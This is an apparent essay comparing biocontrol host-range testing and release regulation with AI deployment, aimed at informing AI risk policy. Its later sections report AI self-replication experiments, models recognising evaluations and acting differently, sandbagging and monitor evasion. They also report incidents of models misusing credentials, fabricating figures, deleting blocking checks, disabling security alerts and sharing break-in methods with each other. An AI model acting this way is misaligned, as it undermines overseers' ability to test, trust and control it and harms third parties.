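Host-range testing is harder for agents that attack insects than for those that attack weeds, and it became routine later. Van Driesche and Reardon (2004), in *Assessing Host Ranges for Parasitoids and Predators Used for Classical Biological Control*, explain that a pest's family may include thousands of native species, many of which nobody knows how to find or rear. Researchers also have to keep test insects as breeding colonies, whereas they can store test plants as seeds.

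Relatedness to the pest may also be a poorer guide to which species a parasitoid will attack. Some parasitoids live inside a host that continues to grow, so they have to overcome its immune system, which may restrict them to related species. Others stop the host's development at once and may choose hosts more by habitat or food plant than by relatedness. A test list for this second group should include unrelated insects that live in the same places as the pest, such as those that burrow in the same leaves.

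Practitioners now seem to choose more specialised parasitoids. In *Non-target effects of insect biocontrol agents and trends in host specificity*, Van Driesche and Hoddle (2016) used the hosts recorded in the literature to classify 158 species introduced over three decades.

| Recorded host range | 1985–1994 | 1995–2004 | 2005–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One species | 1% | 11% | 8% |
| One genus | 21% | 27% | 60% |
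| A whole family or more | 50% | 40% | 12% |

The remaining species had an intermediate host range or were too poorly known to classify. The shift to specialists is large, but part of it may be because people have had less time to find the hosts of recently introduced parasitoids. Even a parasitoid limited to one genus may threaten native species in that genus.

A parasitoid that can develop in a host may still rarely search for it. Saunders, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Chemical Ecology with Behavioural Bioassays to Understand Host Preferences*, compared two tiny wasps in New Zealand that lay their eggs in stink bug eggs. *Trissolcus basalis* was introduced in 1949 to control the green vegetable bug, while *T. oenone* is native. To test how the wasps search, the researchers kept five female bugs on filter paper for three hours, removed them and released a wasp onto the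 paper, where it could detect the chemicals in the bugs' footprints.

| | *T. basalis* (introduced) | *T. oenone* (native) |
|---|---|---|
| Developed in eggs of the green potato bug | 97% | 90% |
| Developed in eggs of the green vegetable bug | 60% | 0% |
| Average time on paper marked by the green potato bug | 36 seconds | 80 seconds |
| Average time on paper marked by the green vegetable bug | 149 seconds | 21 seconds |

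The introduced wasp spent far less time searching where the green potato bug had been, although egg-laying tests alone would suggest that the two wasps are equally dangerous to that bug. The introduced wasp searched longest for the green vegetable bug, even though fewer of its young developed in that bug's eggs.

Field evidence supports this, since only the native wasp emerged from green potato bug eggs that researchers put out around Auckland in 2020 and 2021. But the introduced wasp showed typical searching behaviour in only half the trials with the green potato bug and a third of those with its main host. Saunders and colleagues suspect that their long-reared colony was in decline. Searching trials could improve a risk assessment, but a wasp that ignores footprints in the laboratory may still find hosts by other cues outdoors.

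### How governments decide

Test results do not determine how much risk a country should accept. Under ISPM 3, the international standard, national authorities assess the risk from information that importers provide. The standard sets no numerical limit on acceptable harm.

Under New Zealand's Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Act of 1996, the Environmental Protection Authority must refuse an organism that is likely to significantly displace native species in their natural habitat. If the organism meets this and other minimum standards, the authority must weigh its expected benefits against the harm, and can approve it if the benefits are greater.

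New Zealand's Environmental Protection Authority conditionally approved the samurai wasp, *Trissolcus japonicus*, in 2018. People may release it only if the brown marmorated stink bug, a serious fruit pest, becomes established there. Laboratory tests showed that the wasp could develop in most of the stink bugs already in the country. After the decision, researchers tested the alpine shield bug, which lives only in New Zealand, and found that the wasp could develop in it too. Approving the wasp in advance avoids delay if the pest arrives, but the authority had to decide before anyone could measure the pest's damage in New Zealand.

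In the United States, APHIS decides whether to permit a weed control agent after its technical advisory group reviews the petition. iBiocontrol's *Classical Weed Biocontrol* notes that the group includes members from Canada and Mexico, and that some states also require their own approval. In 2014, Hinz and colleagues criticised the American system for treating agents only as potential plant pests and for treating any feeding or development on a protected or economically important plant as grounds for refusal. They wanted regulators to consider benefits, give more weight to field behaviour and require monitoring after release.

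The rules for agents that attack insects have been less consistent. In 2004 Van Driesche and Reardon wrote that New Zealand and Australia required host-range predictions for such agents, but that American authorities lacked the legal power to require them. The amount of testing depended partly on who employed the importer, and federal staff faced stricter requirements. Guidance from NAPPO, the plant protection organisation for North America, now calls for estimates of an agent's fundamental and realised host ranges and its risk to non-target species.

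The European Union has no single procedure for approving insects as biological control agents, so practice varies between member states. In 2010 England made Europe's first official release of an insect against an invasive weed, using a Japanese sap-sucking insect against Japanese knotweed after a formal risk assessment. In 2015 Portugal released the wattle gall wasp that had briefly attacked blackwood in South Africa. The European Food Safety Authority assessed the risk before the release and could use the wasp's field record as well as its cage results.

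Downey and Paterson argue that regulators often neglect the harm that the weed itself does to native species. They propose rating the likelihood and severity of damage from both the agent and the weed, so that officials can compare the two. Officials have sometimes approved agents despite test results that predicted some non-target attack, because they judged that the benefits outweighed the harm, but they did not quantify that judgement in any standard way. The comparison also depends on whether the agent will control the weed.

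## Where autonomous AI systems resemble released organisms and where they differ

An AI agent is software that plans and carries out tasks with little human direction. Most current AI agents run on a large language model, whose behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can run a copy of the model. Because copies can multiply and act without supervision, several writers have compared AI agents with living things.

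In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) compares advanced AI agents to living things and dangerous ones to an invasive species. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI agents will meet all three because people will build different models, base new ones on old ones, and copy the most successful. He concludes that competition will favour AI agents that spread at people's expense, whether or not the agents intend harm.

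Developers choose which models to build, much as breeders choose cattle, but Hendrycks argues that competition limits their choices, because a company that avoids a harmful but profitable trait may lose business to one that accepts it. He also doubts that training can remove every form of deception, and thinks people may depend on a system too heavily to give it up once they discover its faults.

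Hendrycks makes a good case that some selection will occur, but a weaker one that it will favour harmful systems. Customers can abandon products that harm them, and governments can penalise the companies that sell them. His definition of selfishness is also so broad that it would include a power loom, since it covers systems that automate a job and leave someone unemployed.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates this argument and warns that people may struggle to control an ecosystem of competing AI systems. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) relies less on evolution. It treats any new and more intelligent non-human agent as hard to control, and says the concern would apply in similar ways to a biological agent. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from ecological models. An opinion essay on GeekWire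 lists invasive species among the features of AI at large scale.

Other writers see replication as less novel. *A Biologist's Guide to Self-Replicating AI*, by a theoretical biologist, points out that tools from obsidian blades to telephones have always "replicated" with human help. *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) also considers the threat less novel than it seems. Hendrycks accepts that many things, such as car designs, evolve without endangering anyone, but argues that AI agents differ because they can act for themselves.

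These comparisons mostly concern invasive species or life in general. Biological control is a closer match in one respect, because people release its agents on purpose, for a benefit, and now usually after testing. This comparison is still an analogy, and the record of released insects and toads cannot show how an AI system will behave.

The comparison also depends on how a developer releases a model. The developer can host the model, keeping the weights on computers it controls while users send requests over the internet, or it can publish the weights so that anyone can download and run the model.

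| | Established insect | Hosted AI model | AI model with published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes new copies | The insect | The developer | Anyone with the files |
| What a copy needs | Food and a suitable climate | The developer's computers | Any computer with enough memory |
| What changes it | Mainly natural selection | Mainly retraining by the developer | Modification by any user |
| How people can stop it | Eradication, which rarely works | Switching off the servers | No way to recall every copy |

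### Reproduction

An insect that finds a suitable host breeds without help, whereas the published evidence that AI systems can copy themselves comes from controlled tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* breaks self-replication into tasks such as passing a financial service's identity checks or buying computing power. On 11 of the institute's 20 tests, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By summer 2025, two models had success rates above 60 percent.

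The UK AI Security Institute still thought the models it tested were unlikely to replicate in the real world. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install copies and keep them running. The tests were also simplified, and a real system would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. The institute cautions that success on every component task would not guarantee replication from start to finish. If a system had a 60 percent chance of completing each of four independent stages, it would complete all four only 13 percent of the time. It might be able to retry a failed stage, but repeated failures could attract attention.

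A team at Fudan University reported that two fairly weak AI models copied themselves in 50 and 90 percent of trials. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a commentary on that work, notes gaps in the statistics and explains that the models made running copies on a separate file system. Copying of this kind is more like moving an insect to another cage than establishing it in the field.

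A test in May 2026 combined more of the steps of self-replication. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) reports that Palisade Research, an American group, had models break into computers, install copies of themselves and use those copies to attack more machines. But Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that the researchers told the models to replicate and gave them deliberately vulnerable targets. The test therefore showed that models can replicate under favourable conditions, but not how often they would try or succeed elsewhere.

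In October 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied whether AI models could spread across cheap household devices, such as television boxes. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, completed the whole process in a simplified test. It spread to all eight machines in four of five trials and to seven in the other, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*.

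GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each machine, rather than a copy of itself, because its 744 billion weights are far too many for a television box. Much like sterile offspring, the small models that the researchers tested could not complete the process reliably.

Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and think small replicators may be possible soon after. They are extrapolating from simplified tests, and real devices may be harder to break into. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how people view the risks of publishing weights, because it sells access to hosted models, which compete with models whose weights are public.

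### When copies become a population

AI agents under test reached outside systems in 2026, according to Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, but reaching a system is not the same as becoming established there. A population of AI agents, like a population of thistles, grows only if it gains members faster than it loses them. Crawley and Tanaka express this as

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

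Here N is the number of AI agents, and τ is the average length of one attempt to add more. The N agents work together on each attempt and succeed with probability p(N). A success adds κ new agents for each existing one, and μ is the share of agents lost during an attempt, for example because someone shuts them down. The population grows only when p(N) is greater than μ/κ.

If a fifth of the AI agents are lost during each attempt (μ = 0.2) and a success adds two for each existing one (κ = 2), the threshold chance of success is 10 percent. A group of ten with a 5 percent chance will tend to die out, while a group of a thousand with a 15 percent chance will tend to grow, even if its individual agents are no more capable. Ecologists call this kind of threshold in group size a strong Allee effect, and it can also cause small releases of insects to fail.

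Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory and do not use it to forecast. It assumes that the share of AI agents lost stays constant and that usable hardware does not run out. A large group might be easier to detect, so the loss rate μ could rise with the number of agents N and stop the growth. The model is more useful as a warning about tests, since a trial with a few AI agents may not reveal what a large group can do. South Africa's cage trials of the wattle gall wasp may have had the same weakness.

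### Recall

A developer can stop a hosted model within minutes, whereas clearing mongooses from one Japanese island took more than two decades. This is a large safety advantage, but a thief could copy the weights before the developer acts, and a shutdown does not reverse harm already done. Hendrycks also warns that people may become so dependent on some systems that turning them off would be very disruptive.

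Publishing a model's weights is much closer to a classical release, and in some ways harder to reverse. Most insects introduced against insect pests failed to establish and died out. An unpopular model does nothing unless someone runs it, but it can remain on a disk for years until someone finds a use for it. Models can also spread faster. The cactus moth took 32 years to get from Nevis to Florida, while people on every continent can download a model on the day of its release.

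Switching off a hosted model may not make its abilities unavailable for long. The UK AI Security Institute, using external data up to 2025, estimated that the most capable models with published weights were four to eight months behind the best closed models. If that gap persists, a comparable model with published weights, which nobody can withdraw, would usually be available within a year.

A model that spread by itself would also be difficult to recall, even if nobody had meant to release it. Zhou and Freeman point out that there would be no central place to shut it off. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes the Anthropic researchers' advice to prepare for a world in which such replicators "are here to stay", which ecologists would call establishment.

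A software update could protect millions of computers from an autonomous AI system by removing a security flaw they share, whereas nobody could give Moorea's tree snails a defence against the rosy wolfsnail. But The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* notes that household devices are typically poorly secured, so many of them might never receive the update.

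### Breadth of use

General-purpose AI systems resemble generalist predators, such as the cane toad, more than specialist insects. The same model can write software, answer legal questions and help plan a biology experiment. Zhou and Freeman found that a model with 9 billion weights could get a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. They contrast this flexibility with ordinary malware, which cannot work out how to use an unfamiliar device.

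An AI system that performs many kinds of task is harder to assess than a specialist insect. Researchers who test a weed-eating beetle can start with the weed's closest relatives and work outwards. They have no equally reliable way to decide which computer tasks to test first, because there is no comparable family tree of tasks. A model that behaves well when it writes letters may behave differently when it manages a bank account.

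By analogy with host range, an AI model's fundamental range is everything it can do, and its realised range is what its tools and permissions allow. A company can give an AI agent access only to its appointment calendar, but people who release a toad to control beetles cannot stop it from eating other animals. A narrow deployment is therefore safer than the model's general abilities suggest.

Such limits protect people only if users keep them in place. The UK AI Security Institute classified more than 1,000 public interfaces that connect AI systems to financial tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new interfaces let AI systems take actions, such as transferring assets, as well as read data. The count covers what the interfaces permit, not how often anyone used them this way.

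### Adaptation

Insects evolve without anyone's help, as the tamarisk beetles did when they began to stay active on shorter days. A model's weights generally stay fixed until a developer retrains the model or a user modifies it. An unmodified model is therefore more stable than a breeding population and will have the same weights in ten years.

Developers can change a model much more, and much faster, than evolution changes an insect. A single round of training can add a major new ability, while reviewers knew of no weed control agent that had gained a completely new host. Safety results from before the training may no longer apply. New Zealand had a similar problem when it tested gorse pod moths from England but released a mixture that included moths from Portugal.

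More capable AI models do not necessarily have better safeguards. In the UK AI Security Institute's data, capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how well models resisted attacks designed to make them misbehave. Each new version therefore needs its own tests, even if it comes from the same developer.

AI systems can also pass on information without any change to their weights. In one of Anthropic's experiments, copies of a small model read notes left by earlier copies. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that the success rate rose from 45 to 84 percent by the fifth generation. Insects cannot leave notes for their offspring, and the thistle weevil still preferred musk thistle after about 28 generations in North America. Inherited notes could therefore let some AI systems adapt much faster than insects do.

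The experiment showed that copies became better at a task researchers had given them, not that they acquired new aims. The improvement is also easier to reverse than evolution, because deleting the notes should remove most of it.

### Instructions and retraining

An AI system can follow an instruction to stop, ask for permission or leave certain files alone, whereas nobody could instruct the thistle weevil to avoid Platte thistle. A developer can also retrain an AI system that behaves badly. These differences make an AI system safer than an insect as long as the developer keeps control of the model and the training works as intended.

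As of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had not seen models try to replicate without being told to, which is fairly reassuring. In the Palisade study, too, the researchers had given the instruction to replicate. But systems that follow instructions pose risks that insects do not. An instruction may be careless, and a system pursuing a goal may find a harmful way around an obstacle. Crawley and Tanaka note that AI agents working together have developed intermediate aims that their developers did not intend. A capable AI system can also try many different methods, whereas an insect's diet limits the ways it can do harm.

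### Hardware

AI systems currently pose less risk of uncontrolled replication than insects because they need hardware. A beetle can live on a plant, but a capable model needs expensive computers, whose owners may notice unauthorized use. Anthropic's researchers ran a medium-sized model across 15 television boxes costing about 55 dollars each and got a combined 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed, 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes.

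This protection will weaken if small models improve or cheap devices become more powerful. Ordinary malware can already infect large numbers of devices. Cybernews mentions a network of more than 1.8 million hijacked Android devices, though running a language model takes far more memory and processing power than running most malware.

Zhou and Freeman describe a doubling time of days as slow, which it would be for a computer worm, but it would be extremely fast for an insect. A population that doubled every three days would grow about a thousandfold in a month if nothing removed the copies, while the thistle weevil has one generation a year. The need for hardware makes it harder for an AI population to start growing, but would not necessarily keep its growth slow once it was established.

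### Deliberate misuse

People have spread insects against official advice or without a permit, but they can do little to direct the insects afterwards. Their ability to direct an AI system at a particular person, company or computer network makes AI systems riskier than insects, even if the systems have no tendency to cause harm by themselves.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and add filters that block such requests. The UK AI Security Institute found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, but the effort varied greatly. For one type of request, its experts needed 40 times as much effort for one of two models released six months apart as for the other. Users can remove safeguards from published weights quickly and cheaply, and the developer cannot monitor what they do next. The hosted version of a model is therefore safer in this respect if its developer watches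 for misuse and acts on it.

### Responding to a test

Insects may behave differently in cages than outdoors because of physical conditions, not because they recognise the cage as a test of their safety. Researchers can estimate the resulting error by comparing cage results with field results, as Paynter did for biocontrol agents in New Zealand.

An AI system may be able to tell an evaluation from ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming. It found no model that stated an intention to underperform, but in a few cases models recognised the evaluation and acted differently. Models can also underperform when researchers instruct them to, sometimes subtly enough to evade automated monitors.

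AI systems are riskier to assess than insects because a model that recognises tests may pass a thousand of them and still behave differently in use. Repeating a test reduces chance error but does not remove this bias. One institute detected deliberate underperformance fairly well in small models by examining their internal activity, but its methods were less accurate on a larger model with a more complex task.

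AI researchers have some advantages over entomologists. They can run the same model thousands of times, while host-specificity trials usually have few replicates. They can also inspect and alter a model's internal activity, which may reveal behaviour that does not appear in an ordinary test.

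## What the rules for releasing organisms suggest for deploying AI

An established insect is nearly impossible to remove, so regulators of biological control put most of their effort into deciding whether to release it. AI developers can correct more mistakes after release, but they still have to choose what to test, how far to trust the results, how widely to release a model at first and how to look for harm later. Governments must also decide who has to prove what before a release.

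### Choosing what to test

Most unpredicted attacks by weed control agents were on plants that nobody had tested (58 of 62 cases in the review by Hinz and colleagues). AI evaluations before deployment have a similar weakness. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed sets of tasks that measure known risks. Such tests are useful for comparing models, but they will not cover a new kind of failure. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a failure that test designers would probably not have anticipated. A user told an AI agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the AI agent took this to cover security alerts as well and switched them off.

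Many tests also consist of only one question and answer. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports on a November 2026 Anthropic paper, which argued that such tests can miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops. A model may refuse a harmful request at first, then comply after the user rephrases it several times.

OpenAI looks for risks beyond its list of known ones in two ways. First, it gives auditing AI agents a large amount of computing power to search for failures. Infobae reports that these agents caught models using other people's credentials, deleting checks that blocked their progress and inventing records. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes the second method, in which researchers remove identifying details from real conversations with an earlier model, keep the opening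 of each and let the new model continue.

Replaying conversations is the closest AI counterpart to surveying an insect in its home region. It shows what the new model would do in situations people already bring to AI systems. But OpenAI notes that it captures only risks that occur above a certain frequency in current use, whereas a targeted test can cover extremely rare behaviour. Replaying also cannot cover uses that don't exist yet, much as a field survey in Europe could not show whether a weevil would eat an American thistle.

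Entomologists choose test plants by how closely the plants are related to the target weed. Nobody has an equally good guide for AI, but *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes two experiments that suggest where to look. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure computer code, and it began giving harmful advice on unrelated subjects. In August 2026 researchers at Anthropic trained a version of its model Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. That model cheated on other graded tasks but refused to help an ordinary user plan a terrorist attack. It gave such help only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible.

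In the second experiment, bad behaviour spread between tasks that were set up in the same way, even when their subjects differed. Testers could start with the tasks a model was trained on, then move to others with similar grading and tools, and then to less similar ones. They should also include a few tasks where a failure would be disastrous, as entomologists do with important crops. The first experiment is a reason for caution, because the bad behaviour there was not limited to similar tasks. Developers could check any such guide by sorting past incidents by whether a test had covered the behaviour, as Hinz and colleagues did for plants.

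### Laboratory and field

Caged insects tend to accept more plants than free ones do, so host tests usually overstate the risk to non-target plants. Researchers can partly correct for this because the error is mostly in one direction, but AI tests can err in either direction. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* explains that a model that recognises a test might hide a dangerous ability in order to avoid restrictions, or behave better than it would in ordinary use.

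In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British group that tests AI systems for deception, trained two OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for one model, o3. But the models also mentioned more often in their written reasoning that they might be in a test, so part of the improvement may have come from their recognising the tests. Hobbhahn (2025), who works at Apollo, reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that removing this awareness increased covert behaviour and adding it reduced covert behaviour. Hobbhahn also reports that stated awareness rose from about 2 percent to 20.6 percent in experimental models during reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts.

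Training can make the problem worse if it uses the same kind of situation as the tests. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that when Anthropic tested its model Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like those it had used in training, the share of runs in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 20 to 80 percent over the later stages of training. Host tests don't have this problem, because entomologists do not breed insects to pass them.

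Newer measurements suggest that many models can tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest. The researchers asked the models directly, so the scores don't show how often models consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

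Some models do seem to behave differently when they are told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Peralice (2026) put two Anthropic models in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began by saying that the environment was a test of behaviour. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. The study took only a few days and used one environment. The 34 percent is also not a real-world rate, because Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test without being told.

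OpenAI's own comparison of a safety test with real use found that the test erred on the side of caution, making AI agents look less likely to heed warnings than they were. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behavior in the test with their behavior in similar situations from real use of the company's programming tool. According to Infobae, all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being evaluated in 57 to 84 percent of test runs, depending on the model, but in only 5 to 24 percent of real cases.

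A model's belief about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than whether it recognised a test. Models that correctly guessed they were supposed to heed the warning did so 61 percent of the time. Those that thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, and that the warning might be one, heeded it 23 percent of the time. When Hsu and Arnesen told models only that they were being evaluated, the results did not change significantly, but telling them a right or wrong purpose moved the results strongly in opposite directions. The test cases and real cases were only roughly matched, and the sample was small, with six models from one company.

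Other evidence is mixed too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. A model's written reasoning is also an incomplete record, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. This uncertainty stopped at least one assessment. An Anthropic document quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that Apollo saw no egregious misbehaviour in one model, but the model said so often that it was being tested that Apollo did not think its tests could provide much evidence either way.

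AI developers therefore cannot borrow entomologists' specific correction for cage results, but they can borrow Paynter's method of comparing cage and field results. Hsu and Arnesen have begun to make this kind of comparison for AI, and say that OpenAI is starting to track the gap. Developers would have to repeat the comparison for each new model, because Fable 5.1 and 5.2 responded so differently to the same sentence.

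### Limited release

An established insect spreads by itself, so practitioners cannot test it on a few farms and then decide whether to continue. The developer of a hosted AI model can start with a few users and withdraw access if something goes wrong. It loses that option if it publishes the weights. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out three stages: isolated environments during research, closely monitored use inside the company, and then release to customers.

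*AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited its model GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, so that its capabilities could be assessed, and launched it publicly on 9 July 2026. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it was concerned about their ability to attack computer systems.

A limited release usually reveals common faults but may miss rare ones. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful once in 100,000 tasks. If trusted partners give it 50,000 tasks, there is a 61 percent chance they will see no incidents. If the public then gives it 100 million tasks, the expected number of incidents is about 1,000. Partners chosen for their reliability are also unlikely to misuse the model in the ways that some members of the public will.

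AI systems have also caused harm before release. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. While looking up earnings in a California county, one model found an exposed access key and used it without permission, then made up the figures it couldn't find. Another uploaded its own answer to the internet so that it could cite it. Models also posted messages to each other in an internal software store, sharing methods that led to a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

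These incidents resemble escapes from a quarantine laboratory. They are a strong reason to treat a developer's internal use of a model as the first stage of its release, with its own risk assessment. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in November 2026 that the law require an assessment when a developer begins to train an advanced model, when it begins to use the model internally, and before general release.

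### Monitoring afterwards

Follow-up of released insects has usually been limited, and the international standard only encourages it. The law is stricter for the most capable AI models. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires their developers to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours.

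These duties depend on someone at the company noticing an incident and deciding it is serious enough to report. California's definition mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it would probably not cover a model inventing a county's earnings figures. OpenAI published its six incidents voluntarily. Readers cannot calculate a rate from them without knowing how many tasks the models performed and how thoroughly staff searched for incidents. The worldwide counts of harmful insects have the same problem.

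Neither Article 55 nor the Californian act requires an outside audit before release. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements for four outside groups to assess its work. One of them, the research organisation Transluce, is to spend six weeks reviewing the scope and quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Another, Apollo, is sending six people for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of an earlier promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

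A hosted model leaves a record of what it did, so the developer's staff can search millions of sessions in a day, whereas Louda's team had to cut open flower heads. But the developer's records do not cover what happens afterwards to third parties, such as a company whose network an intruder entered with a model's help. Governments that want to know whether AI increases network intrusions need counts from before a model's release, as Louda had for Platte thistle, and someone other than the developer should collect them. Collecting these counts would not delay any release.

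### Burden of proof in one release decision

Simberloff and Stiling wanted biological control agents treated as guilty until proven innocent, while New Zealand's law sets minimum standards and then weighs benefits against harm. The difference matters for a model such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the safety report, in which OpenAI rated the model Critical, the top of the company's risk scale, for cybersecurity, and High, one level lower, for biology and chemistry and for AI self-improvement.

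On most alignment tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of recognising tests. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI tightened its rules for refusing high-risk requests after finding that users could get around them more easily. The company said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet.

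If OpenAI had to prove the model safe, this evidence would not be enough, because similar scores on alignment tests are weak proof of safety for a model that is better at recognising tests. Requiring that proof would probably block every model at this level, since nobody knows how to produce it. Strict rules in biological control can likewise exclude agents that would have been safe and successful.

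Weighing benefits against harm requires numbers, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose that three months of general release would bring $600 million more in benefits than the older model does, and that the worst plausible accident would cost $100 billion. Releasing the model only to vetted organisations would bring 40 percent of the benefits and a tenth of the risk. The table gives the expected net benefit over the three months. Not releasing the model counts as zero, so its cost is the benefit people forgo.

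| Chance of the accident under general release | General release | Vetted organisations only | No release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −$400 million | +$140 million | 0 |
| 0.5% | +$100 million | +$190 million | 0 |
| 0.1% | +$500 million | +$230 million | 0 |

With these numbers, limited release is better than general release if the chance of an accident is above 0.4 percent. A regulator could not determine with existing tests whether the true chance is 0.2 or 1 percent. Limited release has a positive result in every row, which makes it a sensible choice while the risk is uncertain. A regulator who demanded proof of safety would choose no release in every row and, if the true chance were 0.1 percent, would give up $500 million in expected benefits.

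Minimum standards matter because weighing only harms and benefits can strengthen the case for immediate release when tests are poor. Delaying release for more testing is worthwhile only if the tests are likely to find something, and they will find less if the model can recognise them. A minimum standard avoids this problem by making the developer show that its safeguards match the model's abilities before anyone considers the benefits.

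A government agency decides whether to permit the release of a weed control agent, and one of Amodei's proposals would give the authorities a similar power over AI. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he wants them to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. The United States had no such federal rule when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, writes that AI legislation there had largely stalled but might move once Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. For now, the developer usually both argues for a release and decides on it.

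Companies often argue that holding a model back achieves little because a rival will soon release a similar one. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. But a rival's model would also provide many of the benefits. If it provided half the benefits and caused half the harm anyway, every figure in the table would be halved and the ranking would stay the same. The argument supports release only if rivals would cause most of the harm anyway but provide few of the benefits, which might happen if criminals used a rival's model while the people defending computer networks had nothing as good.

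### Are these lessons too weak to guide policy?

A sceptic could say that biological control adds nothing here. Drug regulators already require staged trials and follow-up, and a drug is easier to withdraw than an insect, so it is a closer match to a hosted AI model. The comparison also fails in several important ways because insects don't recognise tests or follow instructions. And anyone can pick the case that suits them, citing the cane toad to argue for a ban or the cassava wasp to argue for speed.

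Past rates of harm are also a poor guide if developers can change the risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build and govern it. On this view, the share of weed control agents that reduced a native plant reflects the choices of the people who selected them and is not evidence about AI.

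These objections are convincing against applying figures from biological control to AI, but weaker against borrowing its methods of checking evidence. A drug trial follows the people who took the drug, whereas the worst harm from biological control fell on non-target species that hardly anyone was counting. Some harm from AI will also fall on outsiders, as it did on Hugging Face. People assessing AI can just as easily make the mistakes that made released insects look safer than they were, such as ending the follow-up too soon or counting every unstudied control agent as harmless.

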